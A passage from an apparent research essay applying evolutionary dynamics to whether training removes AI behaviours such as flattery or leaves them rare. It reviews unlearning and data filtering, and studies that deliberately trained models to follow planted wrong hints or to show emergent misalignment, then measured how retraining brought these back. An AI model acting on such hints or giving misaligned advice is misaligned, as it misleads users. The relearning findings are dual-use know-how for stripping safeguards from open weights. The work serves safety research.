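The example starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Under all these rules, the population then cycles forever. The next step adds a fourth strategy, Twin, with the same payoffs as scissors. Members have no reason to prefer either, so they leave both at the same rate per member and take up both equally often, and the gap between the two shares closes over time. The population now circles a point at which rock and paper have one third each and scissors and Twin have one sixth each. So at some stage of every circuit, more than one sixth of the population plays Twin.

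Finally, they lower Twin's payoff by a small amount d in every state, so that Scissors strictly dominates this "feeble twin". But this shifts the cycle only slightly, so from most starting points Twin's share still exceeds one sixth infinitely often. In lopsided versions of the game, any number below one half can replace one sixth.

The replicator equation, by contrast, has nothing that pulls the twins together. By the log-ratio rule, equal twins keep the same ratio forever, and a feeble twin dwindles away. Under the Smith dynamics, some paper players who are losing to scissors switch to Twin because it would improve their payoff, even though scissors would improve it more. Mertikopoulos and Viossat attribute the general effect to an advantage for rare strategies. An inflow that doesn't depend on a strategy's share gives it a very high percentage growth rate when that share is tiny, which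 can outweigh a somewhat lower payoff.

Twin can survive more than a tiny disadvantage. In simulations where a win earned 1 and a loss lost 2, at least 10% of the population repeatedly played Twin under the Smith dynamics for any d up to 0.31, and at least 1% did for any d up to 0.66. Under the BNN dynamics, these limits were 0.14 and 0.22, because a low-earning member switches to Twin only when Twin earns more than the average. Occasional innovation is also enough for survival. A slightly dominated twin still survived when Hofbauer and Sandholm combined nine parts of the replicator rule with one part of the Smith rule.

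Their more general theorem covers every rule that meets the innovation condition and three others: the rule responds continuously to payoffs and shares, growth correlates positively with payoff, and the population comes to rest only at Nash equilibria. For each such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy keeps a share above some fixed positive number from most starting points. The positive correlation condition excludes mutation, which would keep every strategy present in any case, so mutation does not explain this survival.

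This theorem shows that such games exist, but not that they are common. A strictly dominated strategy survives only if play never settles down. Once the population comes to rest, payoffs stop changing, members can find the best option even by crude comparisons, and strictly dominated strategies disappear. If users' preferences about poetry were stable and the mix of replies had converged, the theorem would give no reason to expect flattery to survive.

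### Survival and revival

A dominated variant can also survive without innovation under some of the imitation rules that Mertikopoulos and Viossat study. Under one of them, a member who meets someone with the same variant tries again, up to m meetings in all, before giving up. This favours rare variants, because the retries mostly give members with common variants more chances to find a different one. If members then adopt what they find with a probability proportional to its payoff, a dominated variant survives whenever its payoff is more than 1/m of the better one's. With two meetings and a payoff 80% as high, it settles at a third of the population. This happens in a game with two strategies and constant payoffs, so survival doesn't require the mix of variants to keep changing.

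Even if a variant can survive under a rule of this kind, the rule cannot bring it back once it is absent. Mutation revives any variant it can produce, though a variant that does badly often returns only to a trace level. Under the BNN and Smith dynamics, the feeble twin both survives and returns. It would enter from zero as soon as the cycle reached a stage where its payoff beat the average, under BNN, or some member's current payoff, under Smith.

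A developer can deal with a behaviour that merely survives by removing it more thoroughly, but if the behaviour can be revived, the developer also has to stop whatever reintroduces it.

### A simulation with and without reintroduction

*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models three strategies: defending democratic institutions, disrupting them, and leaving disruptors unpunished while penalising the defenders who confront them. With the payoffs Topaz used for the simulations, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. The replicator equation then predicts the same outward spiral as in rock-paper-scissors when a loss subtracts more than a win adds, so disruption keeps returning.

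In the simulations, members of a finite population copied one another at random, with a preference for higher payoffs. Topaz counted a resurgence whenever disruptors rose above half of the population after having fallen below a tenth. With copying alone, resurgences soon stopped. The first strategy disappeared after a median of 28 units of time in populations of 1,000, and only 66 in populations of 100,000. Across all population sizes, the median number of resurgences before a single strategy took over was between zero and two.

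Topaz then gave members a small probability of adopting a random strategy at each step. Resurgences now occurred at every combination of population size and probability. In populations of 1,000, disruptors came back about every 14 units when the probability was one in 100, every 24 at one in 1,000, every 92 at one in 10,000, and every 519 at one in 100,000. Making reintroduction a thousand times rarer made resurgences about 37 times rarer. Disruption kept coming back even at the lowest of these rates, where a given strategy gets a new adopter by chance only about once in 86 units.

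The contrast with copying alone is clear, but some of it follows from the set-up. With random adoption, a finite population must eventually revisit every possible composition, so recurrence was certain in advance and the simulations could only measure how often it happens. Topaz also studied just one set of payoffs. Resurgence was rarest with 100 members and a probability of one in 100,000, where six of the 20 runs had none in 2,000 units. A company with a shorter planning horizon might reasonably treat the behaviour as gone.

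In ecology, *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (2021) examines random versions of a classic model of three competing species. According to Topaz, two versions lose at least one species in finite time. In a third, an extinct species can reappear as if by immigration, and the system keeps cycling with a finite average time per cycle.

Topaz interprets the random adoptions as new actors entering, generations replacing one another, or people experimenting, which roughly correspond to immigration, mutation and innovation. The simulation represents all three by the same number. For very large populations, the simulation becomes a replicator-mutator equation.

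### A possible match with AI

Several researchers have described AI models in evolutionary terms. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism. It counts fine-tuning, distillation and the training of the next generation as reproduction, and changes to the architecture, the data mix or the training on human feedback as mutation. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares model merging, in which developers average the weights of trained models to make a new one, to sexual reproduction.

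The three ways an extinct variant can return suggest a more specific match, but this is a hypothesis that the mathematics above does not directly support.

Accidental drift in retraining would resemble mutation. Suppose the poetry company retrains its frank chatbot to write shorter comments, and some flattery returns as a side effect, although nobody rewarded it and the new examples contain none. Between training runs, the mutation rate would be zero, which no biological organism can achieve, as Hintze remarks. The equation assumes that errors occur at a steady rate, but in a model they would come in bursts, one with each training run.

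Training data from outside would resemble immigration. If the company trains its next model on comments collected from the web, or on another firm's chatbot, that data can reintroduce flattery even if the current model has none. Merging with another model could also reintroduce it, through the weights. The rate would depend on which data and models the company uses, and filtering could lower it.

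Seeking out a removed behaviour would resemble innovation. People who miss the flattering chatbot know what it was like, so they can ask for it, write instructions that imitate it, or retrain an open-weight model to restore it. Hofbauer and Sandholm's condition assumes that members of a population discover the value of a variant nobody uses, which is more plausible when millions of people remember the behaviour than when it is unknown. But demand alone isn't enough. In the equations, anyone can immediately adopt any variant on the list, while a user can get flattery only from a model that can produce it or that someone can retrain.

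The boundaries between these processes depend on how one defines the population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* treats a change in the mix of training data as mutation, but the same change is immigration if the population is one company's models and the data come from elsewhere. Training also differs from mutation because it has a direction. A developer who rewards agreeable answers makes flattery more likely on purpose or by oversight, not through a random copying error. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired characteristics, to the way a model passes on learned improvements to later models.

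If the match is roughly right, the three processes should leave different traces. Flattery that returns through drift should appear after retraining whether or not anyone wants it. Flattery that comes in through data should become rarer when the company filters the data, and flattery that users bring back should be most common where users want it. A company could test for drift by retraining its chatbot on examples that contain no flattery, with no reward for it, and checking whether flattery increases. But flattery could also increase without any mutation. The earlier training may have left a little in the model, too rare for the testers to find, and the retraining may have made it more common.

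## Is a suppressed behaviour absent from a model or only rare?

A language model never gives a reply a probability of exactly zero. For each small piece of text, the network computes a score for every candidate. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives a positive probability for any finite score. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these numbers, so it is positive too. However hard the poetry company trains its chatbot against flattery, the chatbot stays in the interior of the simplex. (The software that draws the text may skip the least likely candidates, which does produce zeros, but this leaves the weights as they were.)

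A positive probability alone doesn't show that a model has retained a behaviour. A network filled with random numbers also gives every reply a positive probability, including an ode by Keats, though nobody would say it had learned to write odes. It is more useful to ask whether a behaviour has become so rare that it no longer turns up in training, and whether the weights still hold something that makes it quicker to restore than to teach from scratch.

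### Reinforcement learning as selection

Within one model, a reply's share is its probability. If the set of possible actions is fixed, reinforcement learning changes these shares in nearly the same way as the replicator equation. A very simple learner shows why. It picks action i with probability x_i, receives a payoff f_i between 0 and 1, and shifts a little probability towards the action it has just picked, in proportion to the payoff. When it picks action i, x_i rises by δ·f_i(1 − x_i), where δ is a small step size. When it picks another action j, x_i falls by δ·f_j·x_i. Weighting each case by its probability gives an average change of

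δ·x_i (f_i − f_avg)

which is the replicator equation in small steps. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a learning model of this family and gave conditions under which it follows the replicator equation in continuous time. Where the conditions fail, Börgers and Sarin found that a second effect enters, called probability matching, in which a learner chooses options about as often as they pay off instead of settling on the best one.

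Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, which adjust the scores that determine the model's probabilities to raise the expected reward. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this method with the replicator equation. Under the replicator equation, each action's score rises at a rate equal to its payoff, so the log-ratio rule applies to rare and common actions alike. Under the standard policy gradient, the rate is the action's advantage over the average multiplied by its probability. The score of a rare action therefore hardly changes, even if the action's payoff would now be high.

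This extra factor greatly slows both the decline and the recovery. In the earlier example, where frankness earned 0.5 more, the replicator equation cut flattery from one half to 0.0045% in 20 units of time and restored it in 20 more once the payoffs reversed. Under the policy gradient with the same step size, flattery's share is still about 6% after the first 20 units, and recovering from 0.0045% to one half takes about 22,000 units. Like the replicator equation, the policy gradient never takes the share to zero.

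Hennes and colleagues saw the delay in a game of matching coins against an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A step-by-step version of the replicator equation adapted soon after the switch, but the policy gradient took longer. When they added a third option that always lost, the policy gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game.

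These results concern a short list of actions, each with its own score. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) made selection easy to observe in a real language model. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice questions that carried the label A or B. The examples featured two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the opposite. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time.

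They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 40% to zero. It could still answer them, since it did so under label A. In the idealised version of this process that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, the share of a character that earns less reward approaches zero but never reaches it in finite training time. The experiment is a constructed demonstration, and most chatbot behaviours don't divide as neatly as Alice and Bob.

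### What a penalised reward leaves behind

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the pursuit of reward does not damage its other abilities. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, use the common form of this objective. Let p_i be the original probability of reply i, x_i its new probability and r_i its reward. Training should maximise

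Σ x_i r_i − β Σ x_i ln(x_i / p_i)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best probabilities follow from rearranging the objective. Define

x*_i = p_i · exp(r_i / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_j · exp(r_j / β) over all replies, so that the x*_i add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r_i = β ln(x*_i / p_i) + β ln Z. With this in place of r_i, the objective becomes

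β ln Z − β Σ x_i ln(x_i / x*_i)

The first term doesn't depend on the new probabilities. The sum in the second term is also a KL divergence, but from x*, so the objective is highest when x equals x*. The optimum is therefore each old probability multiplied by exp(r_i/β), with the results rescaled to add up to one.

This formula also solves the replicator equation. If each reply has a constant payoff r_i, its share at time t is proportional to p_i · exp(r_i t), which is the same formula with t = 1/β. A penalty of β = 0.1 therefore corresponds to ten units of selection time, and halving the penalty doubles that time. The match holds for the end point if training reaches its optimum, but not necessarily for the path there. It fails if rewards change with the mix of replies.

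Since an exponential is always positive, every reply that the original model could give remains possible at the optimum. Suppose the chatbot flatters in 20% of its replies to weak poems and is frank in the rest, and frank replies get a reward that is higher by 1. The odds of flattery start at 0.25. With β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(−10), which reduces them to about 0.000011, or roughly 110 flattering replies to ten million weak poems.

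Training to this optimum is also reversible. If the company starts from the new model and gives flattery a reward of 1 with the same β, the odds return to exactly 0.25.

Whether a penalised optimum can give a reply zero probability depends on the penalty. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, distinguish penalties that become infinitely steep at the boundary of the simplex, where some probabilities are zero, from those that don't. The KL penalty is steep in this sense, so the optimum never reduces a reply's probability to zero. If the company instead subtracted β/2 times the sum of the squared changes in probability, the optimal share of flattery in the example would be exactly zero, but a network with a softmax output could only approach that optimum.

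The formula also assumes that the developer knows the reward of every reply. In practice, the developer scores only a limited sample of the model's replies. Gai and colleagues show that when a correct answer missing from the sample counts as unrewarded, the rarer that answer is in the original model, the less likely training is to raise its probability.

### The sampling threshold

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, go further and call the loss of rare answers "irreversible". They analyse Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of K answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The training is on-policy, meaning the model learns only from answers it has just produced. Their analysis leaves out the penalty for moving away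 from the original model.

An answer with probability x appears on average K·x times in a group of K answers, and its expected contribution to the update is proportional to that number. Among correct answers with the same reward, the most common one is therefore reinforced most, which makes it even more common in the next round. An answer much rarer than one in K is usually missing from the group. It is then not reinforced, and it loses probability as others gain, because the probabilities must add up to one.

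In a small simulation with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that almost all the probability ended up on the answer that was most common at the start. When all the answers started equal, the one that happened to be sampled more often early on won. This resembles the Moran process, where one of several equally fit types takes over by luck, except that in the simulation an answer's success in one round improves its odds in the next.

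Larger tests show a similar narrowing. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics with GRPO and measured how often at least one of 16 or 32 attempts at a problem was correct. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained model did worse than the original on both measures, although GRPO raised average accuracy on a single attempt. A different method, which makes small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well, improved all three averages. So the narrowing comes from how GRPO searches, and rewarding correct answers doesn't always cause it.

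However, "irreversible" overstates what the sampling argument proves. Below the threshold, the chance that an answer appears in a group is about K·x, which is small but positive. The penalised training left flattery at 0.000011, so with groups of 16, a flattering reply would appear about once in 5,500 groups. A long training run can include that many. If the company had by then started to reward flattery by mistake, that one reply would have a disproportionate effect, because GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores within the group. One success among 15 failures gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9, compared with about 0.26 for each failure.

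Lochab and colleagues consider correct answers that all receive the same reward, so a rare one has no advantage over the others when it appears. In their setting, the loss of a rare answer is permanent in practice. A rare behaviour that training has begun to favour may start to recover once it is sampled. It may even recover before then, because a neural network produces all its replies with the same weights. For example, rewarding warm comments on good poems could raise the probability of warm comments on bad ones before any of those are sampled.

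The threshold also disappears when the examples come from outside the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the score of a reply that the developer supplies rises at a rate of 1 − x, where x is the reply's probability. The score therefore rises fastest when the reply is rare, which is when the policy gradient changes it most slowly. With two possible replies, supervised training raises the probability of flattery from 0.000011 to one half in about 6 units of time. The policy gradient, with a reward gap of 1 and the same step size, needs about 44,000. Barzdukas and colleagues relied on supplied examples to build their model, since the original Gemma never introduced itself as Alice or Bob.

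On-policy training can make a suppressed behaviour very unlikely to return as long as the developer trains on the model's own replies. A thousand examples from another source would be enough to end that protection, even if they were included by accident.

### Keeping variety and restoring it

Developers who want to keep rare answers can add exploration, which here means any term in training that holds the probabilities apart from a single favourite. It plays the role of mutation. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much of it a model needs. They study training without an answer key, in which an answer earns a reward when the model's other attempts agree with it. The reward of answer i is then its own share, and the shares follow

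dx_i/dt = x_i (x_i − S) + c(1/n − x_i)

where S is the sum of the squared shares, n is the number of possible answers and c is the strength of exploration. The first term is the replicator equation, since S is the average reward. The second pulls every share towards 1/n. This form holds for natural policy gradients, a variant without the extra factor that slows rare actions down, and Hwang and Hwang prove that the same boundaries apply to ordinary ones.

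Equal shares are stable only if c is greater than 1/n. States with one dominant answer exist only if c is at most n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, these boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.28. Below 0.1, the answer that was most common at first comes to dominate from almost every starting point. Above 0.28, the shares always even out. In between, the starting shares determine whether one answer dominates or the shares even out. If c = 0.2 and the other nine answers are equally common, a leading answer that starts at 20% falls to 10%, but one that starts at 30% rises to 76%.

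It therefore takes less exploration to keep variety than to restore it. A model with nearly equal shares needs an exploration strength just above 0.1 to stay varied, while a model that has already settled on one answer needs about 0.28 to regain variety. The thresholds differ because rewarding agreement favours whichever answer is common, which makes a dominant answer harder to displace. If each reply had a fixed reward, the thresholds would not differ, and steady mutation would lead to the same mix from any start, as with the flattery that settled at 0.2%.

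In this model, the other answers survive even when one dominates. At c = 0.05, the leading answer has a share of about 95% and each of the other nine has about 0.5%, which is common enough for a tester to find. Because this kind of exploration treats all answers alike and preserves their ranking, it can keep a correct answer available but can't make it overtake a wrong answer that holds the majority.

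Hwang and Hwang tested the idea on a language model that wrote out its answers to mathematics problems. A bonus for rare answers prevented dominance and kept more correct answers among the samples, but accuracy on a single attempt fell. The boundaries of 0.1 and 0.28 don't apply to that test, because they depend on the form of the reward and on where exploration enters the update. The equation also gives every answer on the list some probability, whereas a bonus can only go to an answer that the model has written. An answer far below the sampling threshold would hardly ever receive it.

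### Relearning speed as a test

Besides counting replies, testers can retrain the model and see how quickly the behaviour comes back. A little training should restore it if the weights still hold most of what the behaviour needs. If they hold none of it, the model should take about as long as one that never learned the behaviour.

Researchers have made this comparison mainly for knowledge, where they can build a model that never learned the material. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), machine unlearning should ideally produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch is expensive, so practical methods change the existing weights to make the model do badly on the unwanted material and well on everything else. This suppresses the unwanted material but does not necessarily remove it from the weights.

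In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data instead. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (small pieces of text). For the filtered models, they first removed documents on potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the collection. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on one form of the test for the removed knowledge.

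O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining on the missing subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They also point out that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone who can run that many can run more, although good training material on the subject may be hard to get.

A second test in the same work bears more directly on absence. Retraining on unrelated text quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining, and the knowledge came back. The unrelated text can't have supplied it, so it must have been in the weights all along. The filtered models stayed as ignorant as before. By the strictest meaning of "eliminated", under which a return requires new information from outside, filtering passed this test and suppression failed it. (The filtered models could still use the missing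 facts when someone put them in the prompt.)

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, followed this up using medicine as a harmless stand-in, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within documents. At the largest scale, an unfiltered model needed only a 7,000th of the computing power to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about a 30th to match the document-filtered model's.

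They also applied a leading unlearning method to a model and measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The unlearned model started with the worst performance but recovered almost at once. It needed 13 times less text than the model trained with medical tokens removed, but only 1.5 times less than the model trained without whole medical documents. O'Brien and colleagues report a far larger advantage for filtering, but they tested other safeguards, another subject and larger models.

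Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical documents, but at regular intervals during pretraining they trained the model to predict some of the removed documents badly. The table shows the amount of medical text that models with about a billion parameters then needed to match an unfiltered model.

| Treatment | Tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
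| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

The model in the last row was exposed to medical documents throughout pretraining, though only to push it away from them. The model in the first row was exposed only to those that got through the filter, yet it caught up 20 times faster. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model has had no contact with something, because training can also leave it in a state from which that particular thing is hard to learn.

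The first row is also surprising because a hundred thousand tokens is only about the length of one novel, compared with some 20 billion tokens of pretraining. So little text can't contain all the medicine that the filter removed. The measure is how well a model predicts medical articles, so a good part of the quick recovery was probably in vocabulary and style. Correct answers to medical questions would be stronger evidence of recovered knowledge.

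Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that we cannot infer how fast a model learns from what it contains. Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same outputs yet change at different speeds under further training. The researchers prove that no measure of the information in a model can by itself guarantee slow relearning, and they construct an artificial model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single step.

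Another of their examples shows that information can survive almost total suppression. A model with a single weight, starting at zero, learns from one example whether the right answer is +1 or −1, and afterwards sees only examples with the answer 0. Each of these shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction. With a step size of 0.1, a hundred such examples leave the weight at about 0.000003 or −0.000003. The model's answer is practically 0, but the sign of the weight still gives the original answer with certainty.

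Rosati and colleagues also tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. By representing the same model with different weights, they could make the filtered model learn its training questions about as well as the unfiltered one (69.3% against 68.9%). They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own.

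That goes further than their data. They ran each comparison three times for 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues ran theirs to 10,000. On questions that were not in the training set, the filtered model reached 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so the models may still differ in what they know about the subject, though three runs are too few to be sure. The objection also does not apply to the test with unrelated text, which depends on whether the knowledge returns at all without a source. That test is the better of the two for deciding whether something is absent.

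### Why dispositions may differ from knowledge

Filtering has a poorer record with behaviours, such as flattery, than with knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to lead into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from the Maini study and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to retraining.

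O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while a propensity such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. For example, a model can be rude using words it learned from polite conversation, but it can't work out the results of an experiment it has never read about. Nobody has yet run the same comparison of filtering and unlearning on a propensity.

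Rathi and Radford support it with different evidence. Their models without medical knowledge were easy to train to decline medical questions. Those trained with token removal declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxic text lacks this distinction because the model has also trained on the same words in harmless text.

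Flattery resembles toxicity in this respect. To praise a bad sonnet, a chatbot uses the same words of praise it uses for good ones, and the same ability to predict what the poet would like to hear that it needs to be tactful. Filtering every flattering comment out of the training data would leave both in place, and filtering out praise and tact as well would leave the chatbot unable to comment on good poems. Filtering can keep a fact out of a model, but it can only make flattery rare, so the company then has to find out how much further training it takes to make flattery common again.

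## Does suppression survive further fine-tuning?

Developers retrain their own models to add skills, and people who download open weights retrain them for purposes the developer never considered. He et al. tested how well suppression survives further training, using two models that they had deliberately taught to misbehave. The misbehaviour returned in one model after a modest amount of retraining, whichever suppression method they had used, but hardly returned in the other under the best method.

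### Two models taught to misbehave

The first is the version of GPT-OSS-20B that follows planted hints. Its 2,000 training examples were multiple-choice questions, and four in five carried a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion, a snippet of grading code or a note that seemed to come from the system. In the training answers, the reasoning starts normally, mentions the hint partway through and ends on the planted option. Because this habit has a clear trigger, a developer can counter it with examples that pair the same kind of hint with honest reasoning and the correct answer. He and colleagues used 1,000 of these.

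The second model's bad behaviour has no such trigger. Betley et al. had found that a model trained only to write insecure code may also misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. He et al. reproduced it by training GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. In their example, a user mentions being bored and the model suggests expired medicines. Another language model judged 800 replies to eight open questions and rated 29.5% of them misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model. To suppress this behaviour, He et al. had to rely on 500 general questions about legal, ethical and personal problems, with good answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

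### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

A developer would probably first try supervised fine-tuning on the good answers, or GRPO. He et al. tested both, as well as gradient ascent, a knowledge-unlearning method that pushes a model away from the bad examples. Gradient ascent cut hint-following to 0.6% on the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of hinted questions correctly, so the low rate was not a success.

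Their own method builds on a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training is often shallow, in that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has learned to open with a refusal may have learned little about what to do once a reply has begun badly. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive a mathematical reason for this. A change at some point in a reply affects the overall rate of good replies in proportion to the probability that the model reaches that point. Once most replies begin well, the model rarely reaches the middle of a bad one, so changes there barely affect the overall rate.

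In on-policy training, a bad answer that is too unlikely to be sampled is neither penalised nor rewarded, so the model gets almost no training in recovering from one.

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) gives the model the missing practice at recovering from a bad start. For each hinted question, He and colleagues collected 50 answers from the misbehaving model and kept those that ended on the planted option. They cut these off at random points within the first 256 tokens. During training, the model answered each question several times from scratch and several times from the end of such a fragment. It earned +1 for reaching the true answer and −1 for the planted one, and the training updates used only the text that the model had written itself. The same method would give the poetry chatbot the opening "What a stunning haiku, every line of it" and reward it for still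 addressing the syllable count.

As a control, He and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the same fragments, each followed by a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer. This showed the model how to recover, but on hint-following it did no better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model working out how to recover by itself and being rewarded for it.

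### How hint-following came back

The first durability test continued training on the original bad examples. The second used 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, unrelated to hints. The table gives hint-following in GPT-OSS-20B as a share of the questions the model answered correctly without a hint, averaged over three runs.

| Suppression method | Before retraining | After unrelated training | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples |
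|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

All three methods initially cut hint-following from the misbehaving model's 70.3% to below the original GPT-OSS-20B's 26.1%. After unrelated training, every suppressed model still followed hints less than half as often as the original model. After training on 2,000 bad examples, only the PEARL model remained below the original model's rate.

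None of this shows that the models resisted relearning. The retraining test used 2,000 examples, which amounted to about 16 weight updates, whereas He and colleagues had used nearly 190 to teach the behaviour originally.

PEARL gave the lowest rate in every column, but it did not slow the return of hint-following. Under the log-ratio rule, a given selection pressure multiplies a variant's odds by the same factor whatever its starting frequency. Unrelated training roughly doubled the odds of hint-following under all three methods. The 2,000 bad examples multiplied them by about 9 after supervised fine-tuning, 8 after GRPO and 14 after PEARL. The PEARL factor is rough because 2.0% is only two or three questions per run. PEARL's model started lower, but about 500 bad examples raised its rate to 5.8%, roughly where supervised fine-tuning began.

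Some of that lead may also come from extra computation, since PEARL drew up to three times as many sample answers as GRPO. He and colleagues report that GRPO with groups of eight answers instead of four ended at "over 20%" after 2,000 bad examples, which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%.

On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning were both at about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, but supervised fine-tuning held up clearly better after 2,000. He et al. attribute this to supervised fine-tuning's examples, which target the hint directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same examples gave supervised fine-tuning no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B. When the learning rate for retraining was five times higher, suppression of hint-following degraded badly under every method.

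### Why broad misalignment was slower to return

Unrelated training did not bring emergent misalignment back. In the model that had undergone supervised suppression, this training lowered the rate from 3.6% to 0.9%, and in the GRPO and PEARL variants the rate stayed below 1%. The methods differed much more clearly when He and colleagues retrained the models on 18,000 examples of insecure code, made up of three passes through the same 6,000. This test also included the original model, which had never been misaligned.

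| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised suppression | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief supervised training | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

In this test, PEARL did slow the return of misalignment. From start to finish, the odds of a misaligned reply rose by a factor of about 1.6 after PEARL, 4.4 after supervised suppression and 25 in the original model. More sampling explains only part of this. When GRPO drew as many answers per question as PEARL, misalignment still ended at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for a matching version of PEARL.

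GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the model during PEARL training and scored it in the test, so PEARL could have improved the scores GPT-4o-mini gave without making the model less misaligned. To check, He and colleagues had three other models score the replies. After further fine-tuning on 18,000 insecure examples, the share of replies that one of these, Qwen3-235B, rated misaligned was 13.3% for supervised suppression, 6.5% for GRPO and 0.5% for PEARL.

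The relearning tests suggest that misalignment that was merely hidden should have come back faster than it arose in the original model. Under these three methods it came back more slowly, which shows that some kinds of suppression can leave a model harder to corrupt than it was before. But the suppressed models had also received safety training that the original had not, which could have slowed the return even if some trace of the misalignment was left. Another remedy, training a model to recognise its own writing, gave no such protection. Misalignment reached 14.1% after 2,000 examples and 25.7% after 18,000, about the same as in the original model.

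### Relapse or general drift?

He and colleagues did not include an untouched model when they retrained the hint-followers on unrelated data. The same training might have increased hint-following in any model, whether or not anyone had suppressed it first.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran this control on two other models. They suppressed hint-following with four methods that train a model to answer the same way with and without a hint, then fine-tuned each model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions and answers. The fine-tuning increased hint-following in every case, undoing between 19% and 45% of the improvement on Gemma-2-2B and between 29% and 67% on Llama-3.1-8B.

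But the same fine-tuning also raised hint-following in the original models, from 49.0% to 58.9% on Gemma and from 55.5% to 69.9% on Llama. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this general drift, the relapse on Gemma was between −8% and 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. On Llama, the largest remaining value was 16%, with a margin of error that also included zero. They had not planned the subtraction in advance, so the analysis needs repeating.

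The answer also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or in odds. The method that suppressed hint-following most on Llama brought it down to 4.2%, and ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 19.2%. This rise of 15 percentage points is almost the same as the original model's. But if drift acts like selection, it should multiply the odds by the same factor in both models. The original model's odds rose by a factor of 1.9, which would have taken the suppressed model only to about 7.5%. Measured in odds, most of the suppressed model's rise was therefore relapse beyond the expected drift. For the other three methods, which started from higher rates, the two measures roughly agree.

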